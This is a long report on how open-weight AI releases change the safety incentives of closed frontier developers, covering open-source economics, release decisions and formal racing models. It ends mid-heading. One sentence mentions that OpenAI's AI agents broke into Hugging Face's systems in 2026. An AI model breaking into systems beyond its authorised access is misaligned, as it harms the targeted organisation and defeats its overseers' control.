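# How open-weight AI releases change the safety incentives of closed frontier developers

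## Open weights, closed developers and three rival predictions

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. Meta, Alibaba and the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot all publish models this way. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A closed frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best capability and sells access without releasing the weights. It decides how long to test a new model, how tightly to guard it and whether to release it at all. A free rival changes the downsides of each decision, and people who write about AI competition disagree about whether those downsides grow or shrink.

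### What a developer gives up, and what it keeps

A model's weights are the numbers it combines with an input, such as a question, to compute an output, such as an answer. Training is the long process that sets their values. The model in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) has 816 billion weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped guide. Copying the finished weights costs very little, so anyone who has them has most of what that money bought.

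When a developer hosts its own model, every request passes through its servers. The developer can watch for misuse, cap each customer's use, close accounts, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching public access to a model's capability, lists these powers and notes that the developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples), remove its refusals, connect it to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

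*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could not have taken it back. A developer can still ask hosting sites to stop the downloads and offer a safer replacement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judges in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that such steps slow a model's spread but do not reverse it. Developers therefore have to do most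 of the safety work on an open model before release, a point that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also makes.

A developer that releases a model's weights usually still holds back the training data and the full training code, and it can reserve better models for paying customers. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open language models, notes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta launched its closed Muse Wonder models only days before Muse Spark Open. Lambert also describes the licence for Muse Spark Open, which requires a company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta. Terms like these remain largely untested in court, and Lambert expects many users to ignore them.

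Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", usually inaccurately. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition for software, reserves the term for AI systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The maker must also supply the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with that information about the training data. An outside safety researcher who has only the weights can probe a model, alter it and measure how easily its refusals can be removed, but cannot check what it was trained on or whether the developer filtered out dangerous material.

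### The open-weight collective

This report uses "open-weight collective" for the firms, nonprofits, volunteers and hosts that produce, adapt and distribute open-weight models. Most of the leading models come from single firms rather than joint projects. Moonshot makes Kimi, Alibaba makes Qwen, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) makes GLM, and the chip maker NVIDIA makes Nemotron. DeepSeek and Meta also release models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) explains that volunteers cannot easily replace these firms because open-source software thrives on contributed labour, whereas training a model also takes hardware and energy that somebody has to pay for.

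Nonprofit and public projects tend to publish more of what they make. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists EleutherAI's Pythia, the OLMo models from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and Marin among the projects that release data and code along with weights. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

Open models reach users through hosts and adapters. Hugging Face, the best-known host, stores weights for download and can remove a model that breaks its rules. Other companies run open models on their own machines and sell access by the request, and thousands of individuals and firms publish fine-tuned variants. Seven such API services offered Meta's Muse Spark Open on the day it was released, and the download sites included cloud platforms run by Google and Microsoft. Google belongs to the collective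 because it publishes Gemma, a family of smaller open models, but it also competes with the collective as a closed frontier developer.

OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, because it worried about misuse. It then released no open-weight language model for six years. The current period of open releases began with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and the French company Mistral joined that September. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Within days OpenAI's chief executive was calling for a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. Chinese firms kept the lead in open-weight models through 2026, releasing GLM-5 in February, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Hedlin (2026)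 wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models in September were Chinese and that they trailed the best closed models by months. Muse Spark Open narrowed the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models in October, though Lambert placed it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

### What a safety incentive covers

A safety incentive is what a developer gains or loses by testing, safeguarding, delaying or withholding a model. It can change even when the convictions of the people in charge do not. The gains include winning customers who want a dependable supplier and avoiding lawsuits and scandals. Bengio and colleagues observe that reputational, legal and commercial constraints push frontier companies towards safe deployment, and that a thief who stole a model's weights would face none of them. The losses include the cost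 of staff and computing power, and sales lost to a faster or more permissive rival.

Six choices depend on this balance:

- How long the developer tests a finished model before release, and which outsiders it lets in to look.
- Which safeguards it pays for. These include training the model to refuse some requests, running classifiers that screen questions and answers, and enforcing the terms of use.
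- Whether it delays a model, or slows down the whole series. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for the latter. Amodei runs Anthropic, and he wants companies to advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He thinks coordination would let them do so without sacrificing commercial advantage.
- Whether it withholds a model altogether or gives it only to selected users. The risk of losing control of a model depends partly on developers' willingness to hold it back "when something looks wrong", in the words of Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
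- How much it spends on safety research, from which rivals often benefit as well.
- Whether it supports regulation, which would bind its rivals along with itself.

### Three predictions

Two of the three predictions start from the fact that customers will pay less for a closed model if they can get a good open one free, or for the cost of running it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one online marketplace, where usage moved between open and closed models as their relative prices and capabilities changed. An open release therefore reduces a closed developer's rent, the profit it earns because rivals cannot match its product.

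The racing prediction is that the closed developer will bring its next release forward and take the time out of testing, because customers who needed only what the free model now does will leave and it can keep the others only by staying visibly ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies in general rushing out releases when a competitor announces a breakthrough, and often cutting planned safety evaluations short. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised better models and added "we will pull up some releases", in a post that Business Standard quoted in *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. The post is good evidence that an open rival can move a closed developer's launch dates, but it is not evidence that OpenAI tested less.

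If closed developers' testing periods held steady through the months after strong open releases, that would be evidence against the racing prediction. Shorter periods would not prove it right, because closed developers also race one another, and a new model from Anthropic can hurry OpenAI as much as one from DeepSeek.

The relief prediction is that open releases lead the closed developer to race less. In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata (2024) guessed that open models if anything reduce racing, and supported this with a simple model of what customers will pay. Suppose a free model is worth $70 a day to a customer and a closed one $100. The closed developer can charge at most the difference, $30. If a new open release raises the free model's worth to $90, that maximum falls to $10. A developer that anticipates this expects to earn less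 from its next training run, so it has less reason to pay for it. Progress then slows, which leaves more time for safety work.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) turned the idea into a policy proposal, asking Amodei to call for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) derives a related result mathematically. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose under coordination. Actual releases come late and leave much research private, so nobody has tried the full, immediate disclosure that the result assumes.

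Commenters on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* raised two serious objections. The first was that company founders are unusually confident of success, so poor profit prospects would take a long time to discourage them, and until then they would push to stay ahead. The second was that a government that had considered itself too far behind to compete might start spending heavily once open weights brought its researchers close to the frontier, and it would care much less than a company about whether the models made money. A further problem is that a developer earning less rent also has less money for safety staff, so slowing down would not necessarily make it more careful. The most direct evidence against the prediction of relief would be spending on frontier training that keeps rising as open models catch up, without enough growth in demand to explain it.

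Whether open models lead to racing or relief depends largely on what closed developers believe about their lead. A developer that expects another training run to restore a lead customers will pay for has reason to start the run sooner when a strong open rival appears. It has reason not to start if it expects open models to erase that lead before the run has paid for itself.

The prediction of shifted responsibility is about who does the safety work, regardless of speed. Once people can get an open model to perform some dangerous task, a closed developer's refusal to help with that task prevents less harm. The developer's own release then carries less marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, so an expensive safeguard becomes harder to justify. The firm that published the weights cannot supervise the copies and leaves part of the safety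 work to others. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but its model card, which Lambert quotes, also recommends "additional guardrails suited to the specific use case". Hosts, adapters and users then have to supply those guardrails, and some will lack the money, skill or desire to do so. Bengio and colleagues write that when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes, it is unclear who should be held responsible.

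Shifts in responsibility can also help. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and risk-mitigation practices that others developed on open models. And when few parties can be held accountable, a closed developer's accountability may be worth paying for. Artzi points to the value of "having a liable party to turn to" after an attack, as Hugging Face had in 2026 when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. If a closed developer kept a costly safeguard long after open models offered the same capability without it, that would be evidence against this prediction, at least for closed developers.

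All three predictions can hold for a single release. A company might respond to one open model by moving a launch forward a month, cutting the budget for the following training run, and relaxing a refusal that no longer keeps anything out of reach. Launch dates are therefore poor evidence about safeguards, and neither shows what the company will ask of governments. For example, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's debut led Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to the letter even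 though they faced the same rival and, in Artzi's reading, had the same financial reason to dislike it.

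## Why people and firms give models away

Open-weight models can put pressure on closed developers only as long as someone keeps paying to make new ones. In the early 2000s, economists began asking why people gave away software they could have sold, and several have since applied the answers to AI models. The answers explain fairly well why firms publish weights, but they also suggest that some of those firms will stop once they get ahead.

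### Why programmers work on free software

Open-source software comes with its source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) and permission to change and share it. Thousands of skilled people have worked on such programs without pay. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, studied four of these programs and concluded that ordinary economics could explain much of this unpaid work. Programmers contribute if the immediate and delayed benefits together outweigh the time spent. The immediate benefit may be fixing a bug that was causing trouble at work, or simply enjoying the programming. The delayed benefit is a reputation, which can bring respect from other programmers, job offers and investors.

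Lerner and Tirole call this second payoff a signalling incentive. It is strongest when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about the programmer's talent. Open code meets these conditions well because outsiders can see who wrote each part, whether it works and how hard the task was. The same reasoning predicts that volunteers will neglect technical support and simple interfaces, because this work mostly helps people who cannot judge a programmer's skill and therefore does little for the programmer's reputation.

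Reputation does seem to raise wages. Hann and colleagues, whose work Spiegel summarises, followed contributors from 1998 to 2002 on three projects run by Apache, a group best known for its web server software. Those who rose in Apache's merit-based ranking earned 13% to 27% more, depending on their rank, but contributing more code did not raise wages by itself.

Programmers do not necessarily contribute to open-source projects to earn more. Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers on 287 projects in 2001 and 2002 and let each choose up to three reasons for taking part. Of these developers, 58.7% needed the software themselves, 44.9% found the code intellectually stimulating to write, and 41.3% wanted to improve their skills. Only 17.5% chose professional status, and 11% chose their reputation among open-source developers. People may be reluctant to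 admit to ambition in a survey, and better skills help a career too. But in Lakhani and Wolf's analysis of hours worked, feeling creative on the project had nearly three times the effect of caring about reputation.

About 40% of these developers received money for the work or did it in office hours with a supervisor's knowledge. The Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed contributors and found that employers paid 48.7% of them to contribute (Linux Foundation, 2020). Their report warned that nobody knew what would happen to a project if its corporate backers lost interest.

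People who choose their own tasks often leave protective work to others. The Linux Foundation survey is best known for finding that contributors spent an average of 2.27% of their time on security and had little wish to spend more. The full report, quoted in Cloutier's *FOSS Security, and Transparency at the Linux Foundation* (2021), describes this as time spent "responding to security issues", which may not include the care a programmer takes to write safe code in the first place. Many people also abandoned the survey partway. AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020) counts 1,866 responses, of which 1,196 answered at least one question about contributing and just over 600 reached the end. Even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be small for software that so much of the economy runs on.

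Motives like these probably explain much of the unpaid work on open-weight models, such as fine-tuning them and writing tools to run them, but they cannot explain why a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run and then publish the weights.

### What a firm gains

Economists use the term "free revealing" for an innovator voluntarily giving up exclusive rights to an innovation so that anyone can use it. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel argued in 2003 that this can be profitable for a firm that makes money by using an innovation rather than selling it. The firm gains when others improve what it has published but loses when a direct competitor benefits more than it does. It therefore has the most reason to reveal an innovation when it faces little competition, or when the innovation suits its own business better than anyone else's.

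Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, gives the example of ironmakers in the Cleveland district of 19th-century Britain, who freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces. Firms in such historical cases were often small, with little money for research, whereas very large companies publish much of the open work in AI. Habibi attributes this to language models having more uses than any single company could exploit. IBM filed more patent applications on computer-generated language than any other firm in Habibi's data, yet its applications covered only a quarter of the technical categories in such patents. When a company like this releases a model, it gives away many uses it would never have pursued.

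Von Hippel and von Krogh, also in 2003, asked why anyone would contribute to a product that others can take for free. In their private-collective model, contributors get private benefits that people who only take the product do not, including what they learn from the work and influence over the project's direction. An AI company that publishes a model similarly keeps what it learned from training it. It may also find recruiting easier, because researchers like to work on things that other people can see and use.

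The simplest motive is to sell something else. Lerner and Tirole compare it to giving away the razor to sell more blades. The free product must increase profit on the complement (the thing sold alongside it) by more than the firm could have earned by selling the free product. This is easiest for a firm that is too small to compete in the main market or has fallen behind in it, because it gives up very little. NVIDIA publishes models and sells the chips that run them. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and rents out cloud computers that can run them. A closed developer cannot drive out rivals like these by cutting its prices, because they do not depend on charging for the model.

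Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure how much of this return comes quickly, using data on 95 open models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI published between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six counts, including its licence and how much its maker disclosed about the training data, and tracked how many developers built on it. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. They attributed the rest of the motive to companies expecting that people building on one model would help them make a better successor and attract more users to it.

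Their estimate of that help is large but uncertain. Having a hundred more outside developers was associated with the next model scoring about 0.05 higher on an intelligence index that runs from 0 to 1, on which the average model scored about 0.2. The estimate is based on only 62 pairs of successive models. The split between short-term and long-term benefits also depends on costs that Jamison and Yu could not observe and had to infer from the companies' choices. Still, if most of the return does come later, a company's releases depend heavily on what its managers expect, and those expectations can change from one model to the next.

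### A bigger lead makes release less likely

Habibi also tested whether companies hold back their better models. The study compared the scores of 86 models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning marked out of 100, with the score of the best open model at the time. For each additional 10 points of lead, developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release the model. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, the model's own score made almost no difference.

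For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other developers to release a model. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 points more likely to release one than other for-profit developers with a similar lead.

These are correlations, and a few companies account for much of the pattern. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the leading closed models, so the regression cannot separate the effect of their lead from the effect of a general policy of keeping models closed. Habibi supports the causal reading with a mathematical model of a firm that owns some of the applications in which people could use its AI model.

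Let q be the model's current quality, K the computing power the firm puts into its own applications, and X the computing power outsiders put into theirs. If the firm keeps the model closed, its quality in the next period is q + ψK, where ψ measures how efficiently the firm learns from its own use. If the firm opens the model, its quality becomes q + ψK + φX, where φ measures how efficiently outsiders' work improves it. Opening the model therefore improves it faster, but the firm gives up the fees outsiders would have paid, which grow with the model's lead over the best free alternative.

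Publishing a model and selling access to it are worth the same to the firm when the model's lead is at a certain threshold. The firm publishes the model if its lead is below that threshold and sells access if it is above. Habibi calls the range below the threshold the "open source window". The window is widest for firms that own a moderate share of the applications, because a small firm needs the fees and a dominant one can improve the model without much outside help.

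The same mathematics implies that how well a firm wants the open community to function depends on the size of its lead. A firm with a small lead would like outsiders to be good at improving models, because it expects to publish. If its lead is large, it would prefer them to be bad at it, and would gain by investing in regulation that held them back. The numbers in this part of Habibi's work are illustrative, so they don't show where the threshold lies for a real company.

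The argument assumes that outsiders respond to a release by doing useful work. Habibi looked for such a response after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, comparing the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of about 4,800 programmers outside AI. The sample excluded Meta's staff. The researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. It was already rising slightly before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks afterwards, though Habibi found no jump at that point. LLaMA probably explains part of the increase. But the work was also available to Meta's competitors, so an AI company deciding whether to publish a model has to consider how much its competitors would gain.

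### A worked example with two firms

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats the decision to publish a model as a game in which each developer wants to maximise its own scientific progress minus that of its best rival. Publishing advances the developer's progress through the community's contributions, but it also advances its rivals' progress because they can study and build on the model. The developer publishes if the release adds more to its own progress than to its best rival's.

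Take a leader with 100 units of progress and a follower with 80. Suppose that either firm gains 6 units from the community if it publishes. The leader learns little from the follower's model, so the follower's release gives it only 2 units. The follower learns a great deal from the leader's model and gains 15. (The numbers are invented to show how the rule works.)

| Who publishes | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Leader's advantage |
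|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Follower only | 102 | 86 | 16 |
| Leader only | 106 | 95 | 11 |
| Both | 108 | 101 | 7 |

The follower does better by publishing, whether or not the leader publishes. Doing so shrinks the gap from 20 to 16 if the leader stays closed, and from 11 to 7 if the leader publishes. The leader does better by staying closed, regardless of what the follower does. The stable outcome is the second row, in which only the follower publishes.

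Now suppose the follower overtakes the old leader and reaches 110 while the old leader is still at 100. If it publishes its next model, it gains 6 units and its rival gains 15, which cuts its lead from 10 to 1, so it keeps the model closed. The company has changed its policy without changing its goals, and it would have been a mistake to read its earlier releases as a commitment to openness.

The result depends on how much each firm can learn from the other. With only two firms, their starting positions don't affect the result, and the rule compares 6 with 2 or 15. Mladenovic and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a weaker developer's release has little effect on the leaders, which is often plausible. But if a follower found a much cheaper way to train models, the leader might learn a lot from its release, so the follower would have reason to keep the method secret.

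The model also assumes that a developer compares itself only with its strongest rival. Suppose a third firm at 82 gains 12 units when the follower publishes. It rises to 94, and the follower, at 86, is now well behind a firm it had almost matched. The follower publishes anyway because the leader, at 102, is still its strongest rival. A real company would worry about losing customers to the third firm, but Mladenovic and colleagues leave out profit. They also have not fitted the model to data, so it gives a clear reason for laggards to publish first but no estimate of how far behind they need to be.

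DeepSeek's R1 shows that a company close to the frontier may still publish its model. But Jamison and Yu, like Habibi, find a general tendency for openness to fall as quality approached the frontier among the models they studied. They also estimate that openness did more to attract developers to weak models than to strong ones. In their equation, the benefit disappears at an intelligence score of about 0.43, which only the better models in their data reached. One possible reason is that strong models need too much computing power for most developers to run on their own machines, so being able to download one is worth less to them.

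### Where the comparison with software fails

Lerner and Tirole doubted that open-source methods would spread easily to industries whose products need large teams and a lot of capital. They had biotechnology in mind, but training a frontier model also requires both. Outsiders can fine-tune a model cheaply, often with 10,000 to 100,000 examples according to Habibi, but whoever pays for the training decides whether to make the next one.

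Developers who release models also benefit less from outside work than open-source software projects do. A volunteer who fixes a bug in an open-source program can send the fix to the project's maintainers, who can check it and include it in the next version. This works best when the program consists of separate parts. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, learned this after it decided in 1998 to publish some of its browser's code. The parts depended on one another so heavily that outside developers made only about two dozen postings in the first year, and Netscape had to restructure the program.

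A model's weights are hard to separate into individual changes, so a developer cannot go through a stranger's fine-tuned copy line by line and accept the useful ones. Jamison and Yu say that companies instead benefit indirectly, by learning from fine-tuning methods, published data and reports of failures, and applying the lessons to a later model. This helps them, but their rivals can read most of the same material.

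The most important difference between open-source software and open-weight models is that the software is easier to keep improving after its original maker loses interest. Some open-source licences, including the one that covers Linux, require anyone who distributes an improved version to publish its code too. If the main sponsor leaves, others can carry on from the latest version at modest cost. People can also keep using and fine-tuning an abandoned open-weight model, but it will fall further behind unless another organisation pays for a new training run. An ordinary open-weight licence does not oblige the original developer to publish its next model.

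Meta shows how a company's reasons can change. In 2024 it explained its openness by saying that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", a statement that Jamison and Yu quote. By 2026 it was publishing Muse Spark Open but keeping its Muse Wonder models closed.

Alibaba also releases the weights of some models and withholds others. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that the company launched Qwen4-Max in November and claimed it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba did not release the weights, as Habibi's threshold would predict for a model with a large lead over the open alternatives. The decision is weaker evidence that Alibaba has changed its approach, because it had kept earlier Max models closed too.

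### How steady the pressure is

A closed developer should expect steadier pressure from open-weight firms as a group than from any one of them. When one company stops publishing its best work, the companies behind it still have the same reasons to publish, and perhaps a better chance of attracting the community's attention. In Habibi's data, the lead changed hands more often among open models than among closed ones, partly because open developers could build on one another's work.

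The supply of open models could still shrink. Habibi's model implies that as open models improve and become more expensive to surpass, only larger firms will find it worthwhile to train new ones. Closed developers would then be competing with a few big companies that make most of their money from other products. If two or three of those companies decided that releasing models no longer helped them sell chips or cloud services, volunteers could not make up the loss.

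Pressure is also likely to be weaker at the front than a short distance behind it. A company that catches up with the closed developers has more to gain from selling access, and if it does, it becomes another closed competitor. This makes the relief prediction somewhat less convincing, because closed developers can reasonably hope that the firms most able to wipe out their lead will charge for their models instead of giving them away.

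Firms' future plans matter less for safeguards, because people will still have copies of a company's last open model even if the company closes the next one.

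## Formal models of racing with an open rival

A closed developer that faces a good free model has to decide when to train its next model and how careful to be with it. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of these decisions. Most leave out open developers and all simplify heavily, but they are useful for showing which assumptions increase or reduce the pressure to race.

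### What an upgrade is worth

The LessWrong post behind the relief prediction sets out its argument in algebra. Let f(x) be the amount one customer would pay per day for a model that cost x to train. The best open model cost x, and a single closed company sells a better model that cost y. The company charges the difference in worth between the two, so with n identical customers over m days its revenue is

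nm(f(y) − f(x)).

This total falls as the open model improves, which discourages a company without a product. For a company that already has one, upgrading to a better model that cost z would raise revenue by nm(f(z) − f(y)). The open model does not appear in this formula because an improvement in it reduces revenue from the old and new closed models by the same amount.

That changes if the open model overtakes the old closed one. A customer might value the open model at $6 a day, the company's current model at $8 and the upgrade at $10. Over 300 days, the company earns $2 a day from this customer, or $600 in total, if it keeps its current model. If it upgrades at once, it earns $4 a day, or $1,200, so the upgrade adds $600.

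Suppose a new open release raises the free model's worth to $7 on day 100. The company loses $1 a day for the remaining 200 days whether or not it upgrades, so the upgrade still adds $600. If the release raises the free model's worth to $9 instead, the current model earns nothing from day 100 onwards and the upgraded model earns only $1 a day, so the upgrade adds $400 over the full 300 days.

The post's model does not include debt. Suppose the upgrade costs $200 and the company must also pay $300 it already owes.

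| Open model's worth from day 100 | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Added by upgrade | Left after costs, without upgrade | Left after costs, with upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $600 | $1,200 | $600 | $300 | $700 |
| $7 | $400 | $1,000 | $600 | $100 | $500 |
| $9 | $200 | $600 | $400 | −$100 | $100 |

In the bottom row the upgrade is less rewarding than before, but the company cannot pay its debts without it.

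A company that wanted only the highest profit would upgrade in every row. The debts matter to a company that wants to wait, perhaps to test the new model for longer. If the open model stays at $6 or rises to $7, the company can wait all 300 days and still pay its debts. If the open model will reach $9 on day 100, each day of waiting before then costs $2. The company has only $100 to spare, so it can wait at most 50 days.

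This situation is quite realistic because frontier developers have large fixed commitments. But debt creates this pressure only after a company has borrowed. A company that expected the $9 release beforehand would have had good reason to borrow less, as the relief prediction implies.

### Replacing old profits and escaping competition

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a newcomer would, because the new product takes sales from the monopolist's old one. This is now called the replacement effect. In the example, if the open model stays at $6, a newcomer would earn $1,200 from a $10 model, but the company that already sells the $8 model would add only $600. If the open model rises to $9 on day 100, the newcomer would earn $600 and the existing company would add $400. The open release leaves the company with less old profit to replace, which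 by itself would encourage an upgrade, but it reduces the new model's revenue by more, so the upgrade is worth less overall.

In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues described how competition can encourage innovation. A company's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit after innovating and its current profit. If competition cuts current profit more than later profit, that difference grows, and the company has more reason to innovate to escape the competition. The researchers expected this effect mainly among companies that are level with one another. Competition tends to discourage companies that are far behind, because it reduces the reward for catching up.

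The LessWrong model cannot produce an escape effect, because an improvement in the open model always takes at least as much revenue from the upgrade as from the current model. A small change in customer behavior is enough to produce one. Suppose customers pay for a closed model only if it is worth at least $2 a day more than the free one, because a smaller edge does not make up for losing the privacy and control of running their own copy. If the open model rises to $7 on day 100, the current model stops earning anything, but the upgrade still earns $3 a day. The company gets $200 without the upgrade and $1,000 with it, so the upgrade adds $800 instead of $600. If the open model rises to $9 instead, the upgrade also stops selling on day 100, and it adds only $200.

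In this version, a moderately better open model speeds the company up, and a much better one discourages it. The $2 threshold is invented, but some customers probably behave this way. The case for racing is stronger when customers leave more abruptly as a closed model's edge shrinks.

The model also assumes only one closed company. The post argues that this is reasonable if closed models specialise, since each company then has something like a monopoly in its own niche. If they do not specialise, competition between two equally good closed models would push their prices down towards zero. An open model weaker than both would then make little difference, because the closed companies would already have competed away most of the profit it threatened.

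The commenters' objections about confident founders and government spending also apply to this algebra. The objection about government spending is especially serious if a government believes that the first country to get far enough ahead will win a military or economic contest, because open models don't reduce the value of winning.

Commenters also noted that open models make it cheaper to catch up, because a company that is behind can study a published model and use what it learns to train a closed one. Catching up is less profitable, but more companies can afford to try, so an open release can create new closed competitors.

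Another suggestion was that a laboratory may want profit but dislike advancing the frontier. It could hold back a strong model until someone else releases one nearly as good, and then release something slightly better. The post's author replied that this dislike would change nothing if it grew in proportion to the laboratory's lead over the open model, because revenue grows in the same proportion. The suggestion works only if the dislike grows faster than the lead.

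### From speed to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the case where moving faster makes AI less safe. Speed doesn't always have this effect, since a company can also launch a model sooner by, for example, hiring more people to test it. A journal published a version of the paper's formal model in 2016, and later work on AI races often starts from it.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

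If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to cut its own safety and compete. Its safety level is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues did not apply their model to open releases, but suppose one helps the second team cut that lead to 0.3. The leader's safety level then falls to 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

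In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom explicitly connected openness to racing. When everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. Suppose the leader has finished a powerful system but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. If several rivals are close behind, waiting may let a less careful one take the lead. Safeguards that make a system slower or less capable create the same problem. If enough developers are near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without them.

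The openness Bostrom wrote about was broader than open weights and included publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. A developer that publishes only weights gives its rivals less help in building something better, so releasing weights should narrow the gap between developers less than full openness would.

Openness can also reduce investment, as Bostrom recognised. If a rule forced every developer to publish, they would all earn less from new ideas and might spend less on research. Gold's proposed law on publishing weights would be such a rule, whereas today's open releases are individual choices. Bostrom thought voluntary openness more likely to speed up progress, though he cited an economic model in which even one developer that shares its work freely discourages others from investing.

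Openness might also make developers mind losing the race less. Bostrom argued that developers who expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI, whoever builds it, have less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model, this means lower enmity (e). If e falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. But developers would have to believe that the sharing will last, and they have little reason to believe this if a company can stop publishing whenever it gets ahead.

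The number of competitors matters too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a formula for how reluctant a racing laboratory is to accept one more month of delay. The laboratory accepts the month only if it reduces the cumulative hazard of catastrophe (roughly its probability, when the risk is small) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential earnings. The paper sets these values to fit an assumed scenario, in which the threshold for three laboratories is 8.3% a month, but would be 0.25% if a common rule bound them all.

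An open rival adds a competitor, and a fourth laboratory raises this threshold to 10.6%. But the rival's free model may also shrink the prize. If the prize halves when the fourth laboratory arrives, the formula gives a threshold of about 7.1%, which is lower than with three laboratories. The two effects cancel out when the prize falls by a little over a third. The paper does not make this calculation, and nobody has measured the quantities it depends on for a real open release. But the calculation does show that economists could accept the same model and still disagree about whether an open competitor increases or reduces racing.

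The incentive to skip safety work also depends on how soon the prize arrives. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who can skip safety work to move faster, at the risk of losing everything they have earned. If skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast and a huge final prize is close, they tend to skip it whenever the risk of that loss is below about 78%, although as a group they would do better to be safe once the risk exceeds 33%. When the prize is distant, the income they earn along the way matters more and safe developers usually do better. An open follower that quickly erases any lead makes finishing first less valuable, so it might lead developers to behave more safely, provided it leaves them enough ordinary income to stay in business.

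### When both companies would rather slow down

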